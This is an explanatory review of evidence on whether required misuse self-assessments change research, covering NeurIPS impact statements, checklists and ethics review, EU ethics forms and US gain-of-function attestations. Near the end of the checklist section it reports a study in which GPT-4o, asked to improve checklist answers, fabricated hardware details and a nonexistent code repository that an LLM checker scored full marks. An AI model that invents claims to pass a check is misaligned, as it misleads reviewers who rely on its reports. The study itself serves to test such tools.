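# Does requiring researchers to assess misuse themselves change what they build or publish?

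## What self-assessment is and how its effect could be measured

Self-assessment is researchers' own judgement of the harms their project could cause, given on a form, in a statement or by written attestation. Conferences, funders, universities and governments increasingly require it. A computer scientist may have to add a passage on social consequences to a paper, and an American biologist seeking federal money may have to sign a declaration about what an experiment could do to a pathogen. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, write their own risk assessments of those models. Much self-assessment concerns misuse, which means someone else's deliberate use of a research result to cause harm, as distinct from accidents, bias or harm to study participants. Research done for good ends whose results could also be used to cause harm is called dual-use research.

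The question is whether requiring self-assessment changes which projects researchers start, how they design them, and what they publish or withhold. The evidence can show that researchers write something when they have to, and that some report having changed a project as a result. There is much less evidence about projects that researchers dropped and almost no evidence about projects they never began, and current evidence cannot show that a self-assessment prevented a misuse. Most of the studies also cover harm in general, so they count a researcher fixing a biased dataset as a success. That is weak evidence about whether the same researcher would hold back a dangerous result.

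### Who judges, and on what information

The alternative to self-assessment is institutional review, in which people outside the project judge the same question and can demand changes, delay the project or refuse it. The familiar example in the United States is the institutional review board (IRB), which reviews research on human subjects. Some conferences also have ethics reviewers examine flagged submissions. IRBs are not a general check on misuse, though, because US rules tell them not to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*).

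Most real systems combine self-assessment with independent review. OVGU's *Ethics Review*, a guidance page from a German university, describes the process for Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. Applicants first complete a table of ethics issues. A panel of experts then screens the proposal using the information in it, and a closer assessment usually follows only if the screening identifies a concern. The experts are independent of the applicant, but they rely on information the applicant provides. They may spot a risk in the description of the science, but they have less to go on if the researcher fails to see a danger or prefers not to mention it.

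Suppose, for example, that a funder screens 100 projects with a yes/no form and sends only the "yes" answers to a committee. Ten of the projects are risky. Their researchers declare four of the ten, and nobody declares a harmless project by mistake.

| | Declared risky | Declared harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Harmless | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The six undeclared projects are false negatives, meaning that their researchers declared them harmless or out of scope but a competent outside reviewer would not have. The committee never reviews them, so it could improve all four projects it does see and report a perfect record after dealing with only 40% of the risky work. The form would also look accurate because 94 of the 100 answers are right, but 90 would have been right if everybody had ticked "no" without reading the question.

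Auditors would have to open some of the 96 files to find the six risky projects. If they draw 24 files at random and recognise every risky project they open, they will find one or two of the six on average, and about 17% of the time they will find none.

A count of false negatives also depends partly on which "competent outside reviewer" checks the work. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies in which different IRBs reached very different decisions, even though IRBs deal with a comparatively well-defined kind of harm.

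### Four instruments and three moments

Self-assessments take several forms, which put quite different amounts of pressure on the person completing them. The loosest is the open-ended statement. One example is the impact statement, a passage in a paper that describes the work's possible consequences for society. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, began requiring impact statements in 2020. The author chooses which risks to discuss, so a statement can be thoughtful or dwell on something trivial.

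A checklist gives researchers fixed questions to answer instead of a blank page. This makes it harder to overlook a topic entirely, but also very easy to answer carelessly.

A screening form may contain the same questions as a checklist, but the answers determine whether anyone else looks at the project. US universities must choose whether researchers can decide for themselves that a study is exempt, meaning that it is low-risk human-subjects research in a category that US rules release from full IRB review. If they can, a researcher who wrongly calls a study exempt bypasses the people who might have corrected the mistake.

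An attestation is a signed declaration that a project does or does not fall into a regulated category, with penalties if it is wrong. Under the US Government's current policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), applicants for federal life-science funding must attest whether their work is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, the government's term since 2025 for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in listed ways. Applicants who deliberately give a false "no" can lose eligibility for this funding for up to five years. The penalty comes from the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order that required agencies to include it in every life-science grant and contract.

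One document can serve several of these purposes. Under the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), an applicant who answers "yes" in the issues table must write an assessment, which then becomes part of the grant agreement. Promises in the assessment may bind the researcher, and the funder can audit them later.

When researchers complete the self-assessment matters at least as much as its form. Before funding, they can still change almost any part of the project. One of the mitigations the European Commission suggests for possible misuse is to redesign the project around dummy data (a mitigation is a concrete step that reduces a possible harm, such as restricting access or dropping an experiment). That is easy in a proposal but nearly pointless after the real data have been collected. During the work, researchers can still change a protocol or stop. At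 publication, they can mostly just limit what they disclose, by leaving out a method, restricting access to code or data, or withholding the paper.

Bernstein and colleagues therefore want ethical reflection to begin before decisions about data, models and evaluation are fixed. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which is based on interviews with 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, reports a related complaint about conference statements: they prompt authors to think about consequences while writing up, not while designing a study. But researchers know least at the start. Another interviewee, who works on language processing, found it extremely difficult to predict what could go wrong before seeing a system in real use. A single early form is thus a poor substitute for repeated assessment, and the US Government now expects biologists to keep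 evaluating their projects as they go.

### From duty to effect

A duty to assess misuse changes a project only if the researcher notices a risk, admits it, has a reason to act on it, and acts. A researcher can fail at any of these steps. All 20 scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed thought it important to consider unintended consequences, but they did so only when a grant application, an IRB form or a conference's ethics statement required it. This is modest evidence in favour of a duty, since without one these scientists would apparently have given the matter even less thought, but it comes from a small number of people describing their own habits.

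Noticing the risks of research takes expertise. *Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance* (Evans, Beal and colleagues, 2020) finds that a central assumption of US dual-use policy is that scientists are best placed to govern themselves, although they do not necessarily have the training to identify security risks. In a British pilot study by Owen and Goldberg, which Prunkl and colleagues recount, nanoscience researchers had to attach a register of environmental, health and societal risks to a grant application. Very few mentioned the environment and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they described feeling "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

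Good intentions also hinder self-assessment. Several interviewees in Do and colleagues' study reasoned that work meant to benefit society was unlikely to do harm. Some relied on the IRB to catch wider dangers, although US rules exclude those dangers from IRB review.

A researcher who sees a risk may still leave it out of the statement. Prunkl and colleagues list several pressures to do so: everyone else stresses the benefits of their work, writing the statement takes time away from the paper, and a company may fear legal liability if its employees put a danger in writing. They add motivated reasoning, the tendency to find arguments for the conclusion one wants to reach. It is very hard for an outsider to tell an author who hid a risk from one who convinced himself there was none, because their statements would look the same.

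Researchers also need a reason to act on the risks they identify. If admitting a risk has no consequences, the easiest response is to write it down and carry on. One of the computer scientists had worked on a computer-vision project that made surveillance by the US National Security Agency easier, and had come to terms with this because it was roughly what the funder was paying for. Penalties give researchers a reason to act, but can also discourage them from admitting a risk. The US Government will not fund DGOF research at all, so an honest "yes" ends the application, whereas a false "no" hurts the applicant only if somebody finds out.

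Finally, researchers can act on a problem only if something can still be changed. Two of the interviewees recognised a problem only after publication and deployment, and found that they could not simply revise the paper. Evans and colleagues grant that once someone has identified a risk, scientists may have the knowledge to work out how to reduce it. If that is right, outside help is most useful for noticing risks, and a form that leaves researchers to do this alone gives them no help at the stage where they are weakest.

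### What would count as an effect

Studies of self-assessment measure very different things under the name of "impact". From weak evidence to strong, the possible outcomes run as follows:

1. Researchers write words about risk. This shows compliance, and perhaps some thought.
2. Researchers say that they changed something. They may be right, but they are also reporting on their own conscientiousness.
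3. Documents show a changed design, for example two versions of a protocol that differ in the data collected or the experiments planned.
4. Researchers drop a project or withhold a result.
5. A harm that would have happened does not happen.

Many more researchers may say that an assessment influenced their work than can name something they changed. In Stanford's review of AI grant proposals, 58% of surveyed researchers told Bernstein and colleagues that the process had influenced their design, but only four of the sixteen interviewed could name a specific part they had changed.

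A strong effect could be harmful, since a dropped project might have led to a vaccine. An evaluation that counts only abandoned projects would record that loss as a success. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, made a similar complaint about the 2026 policy, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. It said that shutting down broadly defined categories of research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

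An ordinary study probably can't measure the last step on the list, because serious misuse is rare and nobody can observe an attack that was prevented by leaving a paragraph out of a paper. Abandoned projects are easier to observe in principle, but the ones abandoned earliest leave no trace. A doctoral student told Do and colleagues about an adviser who had turned down an idea because it could have "some negative use cases". No funder could have counted that decision, because there was no application. Funders' files therefore can't show whether this kind of deterrence is the largest effect of a self-assessment duty or close to nil.

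Suppose that the funder in the invented example introduces penalties, and declarations fall from four a year to two. Two researchers might have given up their risky projects, or they might have gone ahead and ticked "no". It is impossible to tell which from the number of declarations alone. A rise would be just as ambiguous, because researchers could be more candid, doing more risky work or more nervous about harmless work.

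Comparing the years before and after a new rule can mislead in other ways. A scandal may change attitudes in the same year the form is introduced. The rule may also affect who applies. A few of the Stanford researchers said they had applied partly because of the ethics review, so they were hardly typical. Definitions can change too. The US Government's 2026 policy replaced an approach based on lists with one based on risk, so the numbers of projects declared under the old and new rules are not comparable.

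A good test of a self-assessment requirement would start before the requirement takes effect. Evans and colleagues say that biosecurity policies are often not evaluated or compared, and they ask policy designers to state hypotheses and choose measures from the outset. For example, when the FBI began outreach to biologists, it gathered baseline data on how scientists viewed law enforcement but never set up measures that would have shown whether the outreach worked. Evans and colleagues prefer the approach of iGEM, a yearly student competition in synthetic biology, whose organisers form hypotheses about each change to their safety rules and review cases that the screening missed. The organisers learned from this that matching genetic sequences against known pathogens raised false alarms and also let worrying projects through, so they switched to screening by function.

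For self-assessment, the cleanest design would record the plans of comparable research groups, then randomly assign the groups to different forms, or to either a form or no form. Outside experts who do not know which group received which form would then judge every project, including all those declared harmless. Those running the study would follow the projects through to publication and ask what happened to any ideas that disappeared. Every project can also go to outside reviewers, as long as the researchers first write down what they intend to do. This avoids leaving dangerous work unreviewed for the sake of a control group, which would be hard to justify.

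Sample size is the harder obstacle. If one project in ten is risky, a study would need roughly 1,000 projects in each group to detect a rise in honest declarations from 40% to 60% by the usual statistical conventions, and more if colleagues influence one another's answers. Few conferences or funders could supply that many comparable projects and pay experts to read them all. Random audits are a cheaper way to estimate false negatives, and the US Government's policy allows them for up to 25% of negative attestations a year. CIDRAP reported that implementation was due in mid-November 2026, which is too recent for the audits to have shown how often researchers get the answer wrong.

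## Impact statements and checklists at the NeurIPS conference

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS required an impact statement in every submitted paper. A year later they replaced this requirement with a checklist. The change left a public record of what machine-learning researchers write about the consequences of their work when required to, and of how many still do so when it is optional. The record contains much less evidence about whether anyone did different research as a result.

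### The 2020 requirement and its replacement

In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed requiring researchers to discuss harmful as well as beneficial consequences in the papers they submit. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) describes the NeurIPS rule as one of a series of efforts that began with this proposal. The rule was meant to cover misuse from the start. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that the conference's programme chairs, who run the selection of papers, justified it by saying that machine learning had become so pervasive that researchers had to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" alongside useful products.

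The rule placed few demands on authors, who had to discuss possible social consequences, positive and negative, in a section that did not count towards the page limit. They could write that the section was not applicable if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular use for it. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports that the chairs also said no paper would be rejected solely because of a weak statement. Ethics review was separate, and an organiser explained in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* that a paper with an ethical flag would also need approval from a second set of reviewers.

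The 2021 chairs announced the change in a blog post, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). After reviewing a survey of authors, the discussion at a workshop on broader impacts and similar efforts elsewhere, they had concluded that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The checklist covered ethics, reproducibility and other good practice, and one of its questions was whether the authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts. Authors could now put this discussion anywhere in the paper, and omitting it was not grounds for rejection.

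NeurIPS (2021) gave authors fuller guidance, asking them in its ethics guidelines to comment on matters such as whether their data contained personal information or might encode bias. But a discussion of harms now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed one extra page for this and the other new requirements, but authors could use it for something else, such as another experiment.

### What authors wrote when they had to

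Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper introducing its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words. That statement raises the mean for the 35 papers on language processing from 223 words to 340, so the median better reflects what a typical author wrote.

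About 10% of authors opted out by writing little more than that the requirement didn't apply to them. The exact figure depends on judgement calls, but not enough to matter. Ashurst and colleagues assumed that anything over 60 words was a real attempt and read the 361 shorter statements themselves. They found 74 of these ambiguous, for example because the authors called the section inapplicable but then mentioned a real-world use, and counted 45 of the 74 among the 185 opt-outs. A stricter or looser reading would have given a figure between 7% and 11%.

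The differences between fields are larger. A quarter of theory authors opted out, and nearly as many in optimisation, compared with 2% in applications and 1% in the social aspects of machine learning. NeurIPS had told theory authors that they could skip the exercise, so their high opt-out rate isn't necessarily a sign of laziness, and it is perhaps more surprising that 75% of them wrote something.

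Ashurst and colleagues counted words to see whether authors dwelt on benefits. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times in the average statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Synonyms of "strength" appeared about twice as often as synonyms of "limitation". This is a crude proxy, as they acknowledge, because an author who writes that a method could help hospitals has described a benefit without using any word on the list. But the result agrees with their summary of a study by Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, who read a sample of 300 statements from the same year. Some authors in that sample left out negative impacts, some declared that there were none, and some mentioned them briefly. The most common topics were bias (24% of the sample), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%).

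Bias and robustness are mostly about systems that fail or treat people unfairly, not about people who use them to do harm. The word "malicious" occurs 113 times in the full set of statements, so at most 6% of them contain it. Other words can express the same worry, so this is only a rough indication. Still, misuse does not seem to have been a main concern for most authors, even though the chairs had named it as a reason for the rule.

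Many authors may not have known what the organisers wanted. Some discussed only benefits, some only the effect on their own technical field, and some only reproducibility. One group considered what might happen within about six months. Ashurst and colleagues suspect that some authors confused the requirement with the "broader impact" sections of grant applications, where applicants are often expected to promote the benefits of their work.

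Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed researchers online and received 50 responses, 74% of them from people who had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Among those who had submitted, 83.8% said the co-authors wrote the statement without outside help. The vast majority spent less than two hours on it. One respondent wrote, "I wasn't particularly rigorous about it," and another remarked, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." More than 75% believed that the statements were not taken into account at all, and almost 90% thought it unclear how reviewers would judge them. Most of those who had spent under an hour had their papers accepted.

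These percentages come from about 37 people in a year when NeurIPS received over 9,000 submissions. Even if the 37 had been chosen at random, the true share of authors who worked without help could be anywhere from roughly 69% to 92%. But Abuhamad and Rheault recruited respondents through Slack, email lists and social media, collected no demographic information, and did not compare their respondents with NeurIPS authors as a whole. People with strong opinions about the requirement were probably more likely to answer. The survey is decent evidence that some authors treated the statement as a chore, but it gives only a poor estimate of how many did. Its questions also covered how authors wrote the statement and how reviewers received it, so the published results include no count of authors who changed their research.

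### What happened when the statement became optional

The organisers changed the rule in 2021 for their own reasons, which created a natural experiment. Liu and colleagues found a discussion of societal impact in 768 of the papers accepted that year, or 32.9%. In 2020, about 90% of accepted papers contained a real attempt at one. The gap would be a little wider if both years were counted the same way, because some 2021 authors wrote only that theoretical work like theirs has no impact on society, which would often have counted as opting out in 2020.

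Liu and colleagues could not read all of the roughly 2,300 papers, so they used software to find discussions of impact. Because authors no longer had to put the discussion under its own heading, the program searched for five phrases, such as "broader impact" and "negative impact", and copied the text from the first match to the next section heading. It would miss a paper that discussed surveillance at length without using any of the phrases. To check how often this happened, Liu and colleagues read a dozen of the 1,566 papers in which the program found none of the phrases, and they found no discussion of impact.

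A dozen papers are too few to show how many discussions the program missed. If 22% of the passed-over papers had contained one, a random dozen would still have had about a one-in-twenty chance of including none, and the true share of papers with a statement would be about 48%, not 33%. The program could also make the opposite mistake and count, for example, a sentence about the negative impact of noise on accuracy. Liu and colleagues checked an early version's output against the original text of 72 papers and then revised the program. Even if the true share was 48%, though, many authors stopped writing statements once they were allowed to.

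A study of AI music research supports the same conclusion. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) looked at two conferences with different rules. In 2024, ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval, gave authors an optional page for ethics beyond the normal limit. NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, requires an ethics statement.

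| Conference | Rule | Papers with a statement |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Required, with an opt-out | About 90% of 1,898 (opt-outs excluded) |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Encouraged | 32.9% of 2,334 |
| ISMIR 2024 | Optional extra page | 28% of 133 |
| NIME 2024 and 2025, AI-related papers | Required | 49 of 50 |

Participation was about the same under the two optional schemes, even though they ran in different communities three years apart. This makes it less likely that the drop at NeurIPS was specific to that year. The ISMIR figure also suggests that page limits were not the main obstacle, because 72% of authors there left the page empty even though it did not count toward the limit.

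Requiring a statement is easier than getting researchers to write a thoughtful one. Most of the NIME statements were a single paragraph that followed the wording of the guidelines, and few went much beyond funding and how the researchers had recruited participants. In fairness, the guidelines mentioned funding, conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare, but not misuse. At ISMIR, 37 authors or teams used the free page, but six of them reported only that an IRB had approved the project, and two others included little or no ethical discussion. The remaining 29 described possible harms, most often copyright infringement. Five mentioned the imitation of people's voices, which is about as close as this literature comes to deliberate misuse.

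So a requirement has a large effect on whether researchers write about harm, but the 2021 figures can't show whether it has a large effect on whether they think about it. Authors who wrote no statement still had to answer a checklist question, and some may have considered it carefully and decided that their proof or optimiser was harmless. Others may have written 100 words in 2020 without any thought. Even the change in writing can't be attributed entirely to dropping the requirement, because of other changes in 2021, including the page limit, the guidance and the new emphasis on negative impacts.

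### From writing about harm to changing the research

All these counts come from finished papers, so they miss any project or result that a researcher gave up because of its dangers. Most authors in 2020 would also have had little chance to redesign their work. Ashurst and colleagues note that authors received little warning of the requirement, and many of the experiments must have been under way or complete by the time they heard of it.

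A few of the statements do describe action to reduce harm. Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 statements from 2021 to see what the authors proposed to do about the harms they described. Twenty-six (11%) proposed a mitigation, although the guidelines called for authors to discuss one wherever they had identified a harm. Only five (2.2%) reported a mitigation that the authors had carried out. If the sample is representative, about 17 papers in the whole conference reported one, or 0.7% of those accepted.

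Even the five are ambiguous. In one of them, the authors worried about the environmental impact of training transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, and pointed to their own approximation algorithm, which needs far less computation. A faster algorithm is a contribution to machine learning in its own right, so they may well have developed it for that reason and noticed the environmental benefit when they wrote the statement. Other authors may have reduced a risk and described this in the methods section, which Liu and colleagues did not examine. The 2.2% therefore measures what people reported in their statements, and the number of papers that the requirement improved could be lower or higher.

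The proposals were often vague. One statement warned that the algorithm might help someone identify and discriminate against minorities, and said that nobody should use the method for any purpose with a negative social impact, but it suggested no steps to prevent such use. A more useful statement dealt with an attack on the privacy of medical data and listed technical settings that would reduce the risk.

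Misuse came up in 33 of the 231 statements (14%), usually with deepfakes, fake news or surveillance as the example. Authors tended to say that their work could be used for both good and harm. Finding the flaws in a neural network, for example, helps its owner to repair them and an attacker to exploit them. This is true of much security research, but many authors concluded from it that they could not control the outcome. One team wrote that others could use its work on video for purposes "beyond our control". Other authors left the problem to practitioners, to their whole subfield or to future research.

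Some of these excuses have merit. The inventor of a general clustering method can't do much about a police force that applies it badly five years later. But authors do control whether to release code and trained models, which experiments to include, and how much detail to give about an attack. Liu and colleagues suggest that the exercise could even backfire, because people who repeatedly write that the consequences are outside their control may come to believe it more firmly. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture, because they have no before-and-after measurements of authors' beliefs.

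Interviews are a better way to find out what changed a project. Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists, 18 of whom had seen their research have unintended consequences. Of those 18, 13 described how the experience had affected later decisions. Three had dropped a project or an idea. Others had adjusted a current project, taken up a new direction or brought in experts. One doctoral student changed research topics after a video of her project reached Reddit and commenters raised something she had not thought of. Another had released a demonstration of a language system, expecting hardly anybody to try it. The public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and she spent nights debugging it and issued a public disclaimer.

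In these cases, the researchers were reacting to something that had already happened. They gave impact statements much less credit. A computer-vision student called the statements a bandage on a deeper wound, because the deeper question was whether a project should go ahead at all, and doubted that reviewers considered them when judging papers. A professor of human-computer interaction regarded them as formalities that researchers complete in order to publish. Do and colleagues interviewed 20 people, selected for variety, so the proportions can't be generalized to all computer scientists. Embarrassing events are also easier to remember than an hour spent on a form. Still, these researchers were evidently willing to change course when a harm became concrete to them, which suggests that they do care. A written assessment has to make a harm feel that concrete before it occurs, and a short paragraph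 at the end of a finished paper is a weak way to do that.

### The checklist since 2021

NeurIPS still uses the checklist, and other organisers have copied it. ACL Rolling Review, the shared peer-review system for conferences on language processing, bases its own checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, has stayed closer to the older model and provides an extra page for impact statements, according to Barnett and colleagues. They would like NeurIPS to reconsider its approach because they think a "long and tedious checklist" leads researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy and doesn't reach the papers' readers.

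In the current version, authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and justify the answer in a line or two. Question 10 is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. Question 11 is whether it describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse. The accompanying guidelines suggest usage rules, access restrictions and safety filters. Question 11 comes closest to requiring action, since authors can't honestly describe a safeguard that doesn't exist. However, they can avoid it by answering that their paper poses no such risk, and they are the first to judge whether that is true.

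The guidelines also limit what authors need to consider. Authors should point out a harmful application if there is a direct path to it, such as better image generators leading to deepfakes. They needn't point out that a generic method for training neural networks would let people build deepfake generators faster. This spares theorists a good deal of empty speculation. It also means that researchers whose work makes every application easier to build, including dangerous ones, don't have to account for that contribution in any individual paper.

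Researchers can answer the checklist honestly without changing their work, as a paper from November 2026 shows. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026), by three researchers at Meta, describes AI agents that propose, train and test improvements to a search system with over a billion requests a day. The researchers answer "no" to question 10, explaining that the paper covers benefits but gives no comparably concrete discussion of risks such as unsafe model changes, increased use of computing power or unequal effects on users. The checklist evidently led them to name some risks but not to discuss them in the paper, though a paragraph might have been enough. This is a single example and may not be typical.

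A trial at NeurIPS 2024 tested whether feedback would make authors take the checklist more seriously. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) built a tool that sent each checklist answer, along with the full paper, to OpenAI's GPT-4. The model checked the answer against the paper, suggested improvements and gave a score. Authors could use the tool before they submitted their papers, and the conference's reviewers never saw the results. Volunteers made 234 submissions to the tool, covering 184 different papers. It recommended improvements on at least eight of the 15 questions for every submission, and on 12 or more for over half of them.

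Of the 63 people who answered a survey afterwards, 70% said they would change their paper or their checklist. Thirty-five responses described specific revisions. The most common, in 14 responses, was to improve the justifications on the checklist itself. Six mentioned adding details about experiments, data or computing. Two people had found a checklist answer they had filled in wrongly.

Goldberg and colleagues also compared versions in the 40 cases where authors submitted the same paper more than once. In 39 of these, the authors rewrote at least one justification, and more than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. In 22, they changed at least one answer, although one of these had started with a blank form. Three authors changed their answer on societal impacts from "not applicable" to "yes". They could have recognised a consequence they had overlooked, which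 would be a small but real success, or they could have added a sentence to satisfy the tool.

There was no control group, so nobody knows how many authors would have made the same revisions before the deadline anyway. The participants were volunteers who had signed up for feedback, and most of them didn't answer the final survey. Goldberg and colleagues decline to say that the tool caused the changes. They also found that the tool could not reliably distinguish between papers on the question of whether the research conformed to the NeurIPS code of ethics, because its answers varied about as much between repeated runs on the same paper as between different papers. Repeated runs agreed much better on the other 14 questions. GPT-4 is a weak model by the standards of late 2026, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes.

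They then examined how easily authors could game such a tool if a conference used it to check compliance. A second model, GPT-4o, had three attempts to rewrite the justifications for all 234 submissions in response to the tool's feedback, without changing the papers. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new text was fabricated. The model described hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and supplied a placeholder address for a code repository that didn't exist, and the tool gave these answers full marks. Better models will presumably help both the tool and the people trying to game it. An automated check of what authors write about their work rewards better writing, which now takes very little effort. Checking whether a safeguard exists would require examining the safeguard itself.

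### The case for giving statements longer

Ashurst and colleagues think that one year is not enough to judge the 2020 requirement. Authors had few examples to follow, thin official guidance and almost no incentive to do more than the minimum, so the results may be due more to the hasty launch than to impact statements themselves. Many researchers wanted to do better, or at least wanted help. Of Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents, 92% said that examples would have been most useful to them. Some valued the exercise because it forced them to reflect.

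A few research teams took the requirement very seriously. The GPT-3 impact statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and the paper's authors included people whose main contribution was analyzing these questions. Involving such people changes a research project more than adding a paragraph of text does. It is unclear whether the NeurIPS requirement caused this, because OpenAI may have wanted the analysis anyway.

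The best argument that the requirement needed more time is that nearly everybody wrote the first year's statements after doing the research. Researchers who know that next year's paper will need a statement can think about it while choosing their next project, which is when Liu and colleagues would like authors to start. That effect could only have appeared from the second year onwards, and by then NeurIPS had withdrawn the requirement. The low figures for 2020 therefore don't rule out that the requirement would have mattered more by 2023 if NeurIPS had kept it.

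But practice can also make a form easier to fill in without thought. One of Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents expected the statements to become "pro forma with time", since authors could borrow from previous years' papers. Examples might teach people to think harder or merely give them something to copy, and the stock paragraphs at NIME look more like copying. The NIME guidelines were about funding and consent, so they aren't a close parallel to a well-designed question about misuse. Still, nothing in the later evidence suggests that statements have become much more searching by themselves. The average ISMIR statement in 2024 was 169 words long, the same as the NeurIPS average in 2020.

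On balance, the optimists have shown that the 2020 experiment was too short, but not that a longer one would have worked. Finding out would take a study that followed research groups' plans for several years. Even the simpler task of tracking what authors write has become harder since the switch to a checklist, because the discussion of harms can now appear anywhere in the paper instead of in its own section. Ashurst and colleagues warned that this might happen.

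## What ethics reviewers at the same conference changed

NeurIPS relies partly on authors to judge their own work, but since 2020 ethics reviewers have also carried out a limited form of institutional review.

### How a paper reaches the ethics reviewers

Technical reviewers read a paper first and judge whether the work is correct and new. In 2020 they also had to answer a yes-or-no question about whether the submission raised ethical concerns, and NeurIPS instructed them in its *Reviewer Guidelines* to score the paper independently of their answer. If a reviewer raised a concern and the area chair, who oversees the paper's reviews, agreed, the paper could go to specialists in ethics and machine learning.

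The organisers loosened this procedure in 2021. According to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Bengio, Raji and colleagues, a single flag from a technical reviewer or area chair was now enough to send a paper to ethics review, even if the paper had no chance of acceptance. The conference aimed to assign two ethics reviewers to each flagged paper. These reviewers wrote comments, the authors could reply, and the area chair weighed the technical and ethical reviews together. The conference's chairs decided the few most serious cases, and could reject a paper or accept it on condition that the authors made certain changes.

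The ethics reviews arrived after the technical ones, so authors already knew their scores. The organisers described the process as "educational, not prohibitive", which helps explain why most requests were mild.

### Grounds for rejection in 2020

*The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, quotes the programme chairs' account of the 2020 pilot. The chairs had 22 ethics reviewers and sent them only flagged papers with strong technical reviews. Of more than 9,000 submissions, 13 qualified, as Prunkl and colleagues also report. The conference rejected four, accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic datasets, and presumably accepted the other two without conditions.

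All 13 papers had strong technical reviews, so the four that were rejected would probably have been accepted without the ethics review. That makes them unusually clear cases of outside review changing what a conference published. However, the chairs don't explain in their account what was wrong with the four papers, and the blogger complained that he couldn't tell what criteria the reviewers had used.

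Sources conflict on whether NeurIPS could reject a paper on ethical grounds alone in 2020. Liu and colleagues write that it could not do so until 2021. But in its 2020 *Call For Papers*, NeurIPS warned that it might reject a submission for ethical reasons "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". Its examples were work that reinforces unfair bias and work whose primary purpose is harm or injury.

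The confusion may come from the NeurIPS (2020) FAQ for authors, in which the organisers said that they would not reject a paper "solely on the basis of the Broader Impact Section". That ruled out rejecting a paper for a poor statement, but a paper with harmful methods could still be rejected. The chairs reported four papers "rejected because of ethical considerations", so the call for papers describes what happened more accurately. Two years later, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, participants were still asking whether ethical problems alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper.

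### What reviewers asked for in 2021

Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. Reviewers mostly asked for more text. In 64 reviews (67%) they recommended adding material, such as a discussion of misuse or documentation for a dataset, and in six (6%) they recommended removing something. Under a second classification, reviewers asked authors to identify or discuss a problem in 49 reviews and asked for steps to reduce it in 26 (27%). Even in some of those 26, they would have accepted a fuller discussion of possible mitigations. One reviewer thought that a paper demonstrating a privacy attack should ideally include a defence, but said that a better discussion of existing protections would also help.

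Liu and colleagues don't separately count requests to change data or restrict release. The six removals give some idea of the more demanding requests. One reviewer wanted to cut experiments that predicted whether people were attractive, and another wanted to remove an example attack. A third objected to a collection of 80 million small images that its creators had retracted. The researchers using it agreed to replace it, saying they had used it only because an earlier paper had. Bengio and colleagues add that some reviewers recommended limits on distributing data or code, but don't say how many.

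Outside reviewers sometimes accepted an excuse that authors also make in impact statements, that a danger is common to the whole field. One wrote that the possible misuse of an image-generating method was not unique to the paper and shouldn't prevent its acceptance. Others also saw a field-wide problem but asked the authors to address it more thoroughly.

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and in every reply they were open to at least some of the suggestions. But Liu and colleagues found that the conference verified changes only when it had made acceptance conditional on them, and otherwise relied on a promise to revise. Bengio and colleagues report that eight papers had such conditions, and that the conference eventually accepted all eight.

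The public reviews probably also make authors seem more responsive than they were. Bengio and colleagues count 452 ethics reviews in total, of which only 140 (31%) received a reply. Authors answered 58% of the public reviews and, if the two counts are comparable, about 24% of the others. This is understandable, since authors have little reason to debate the ethics of a paper that is about to be rejected.

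### Why the 215 rejections are weak evidence

Liu and colleagues mention another 215 rejected papers with ethics reviews that are not public. Ethical concerns apparently did not cause most of these rejections, since Bengio and colleagues report that the chairs rejected exactly one main-track paper on ethical grounds. Its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final version was due. A separate track for datasets and benchmarks rejected one more, partly for ethical reasons.

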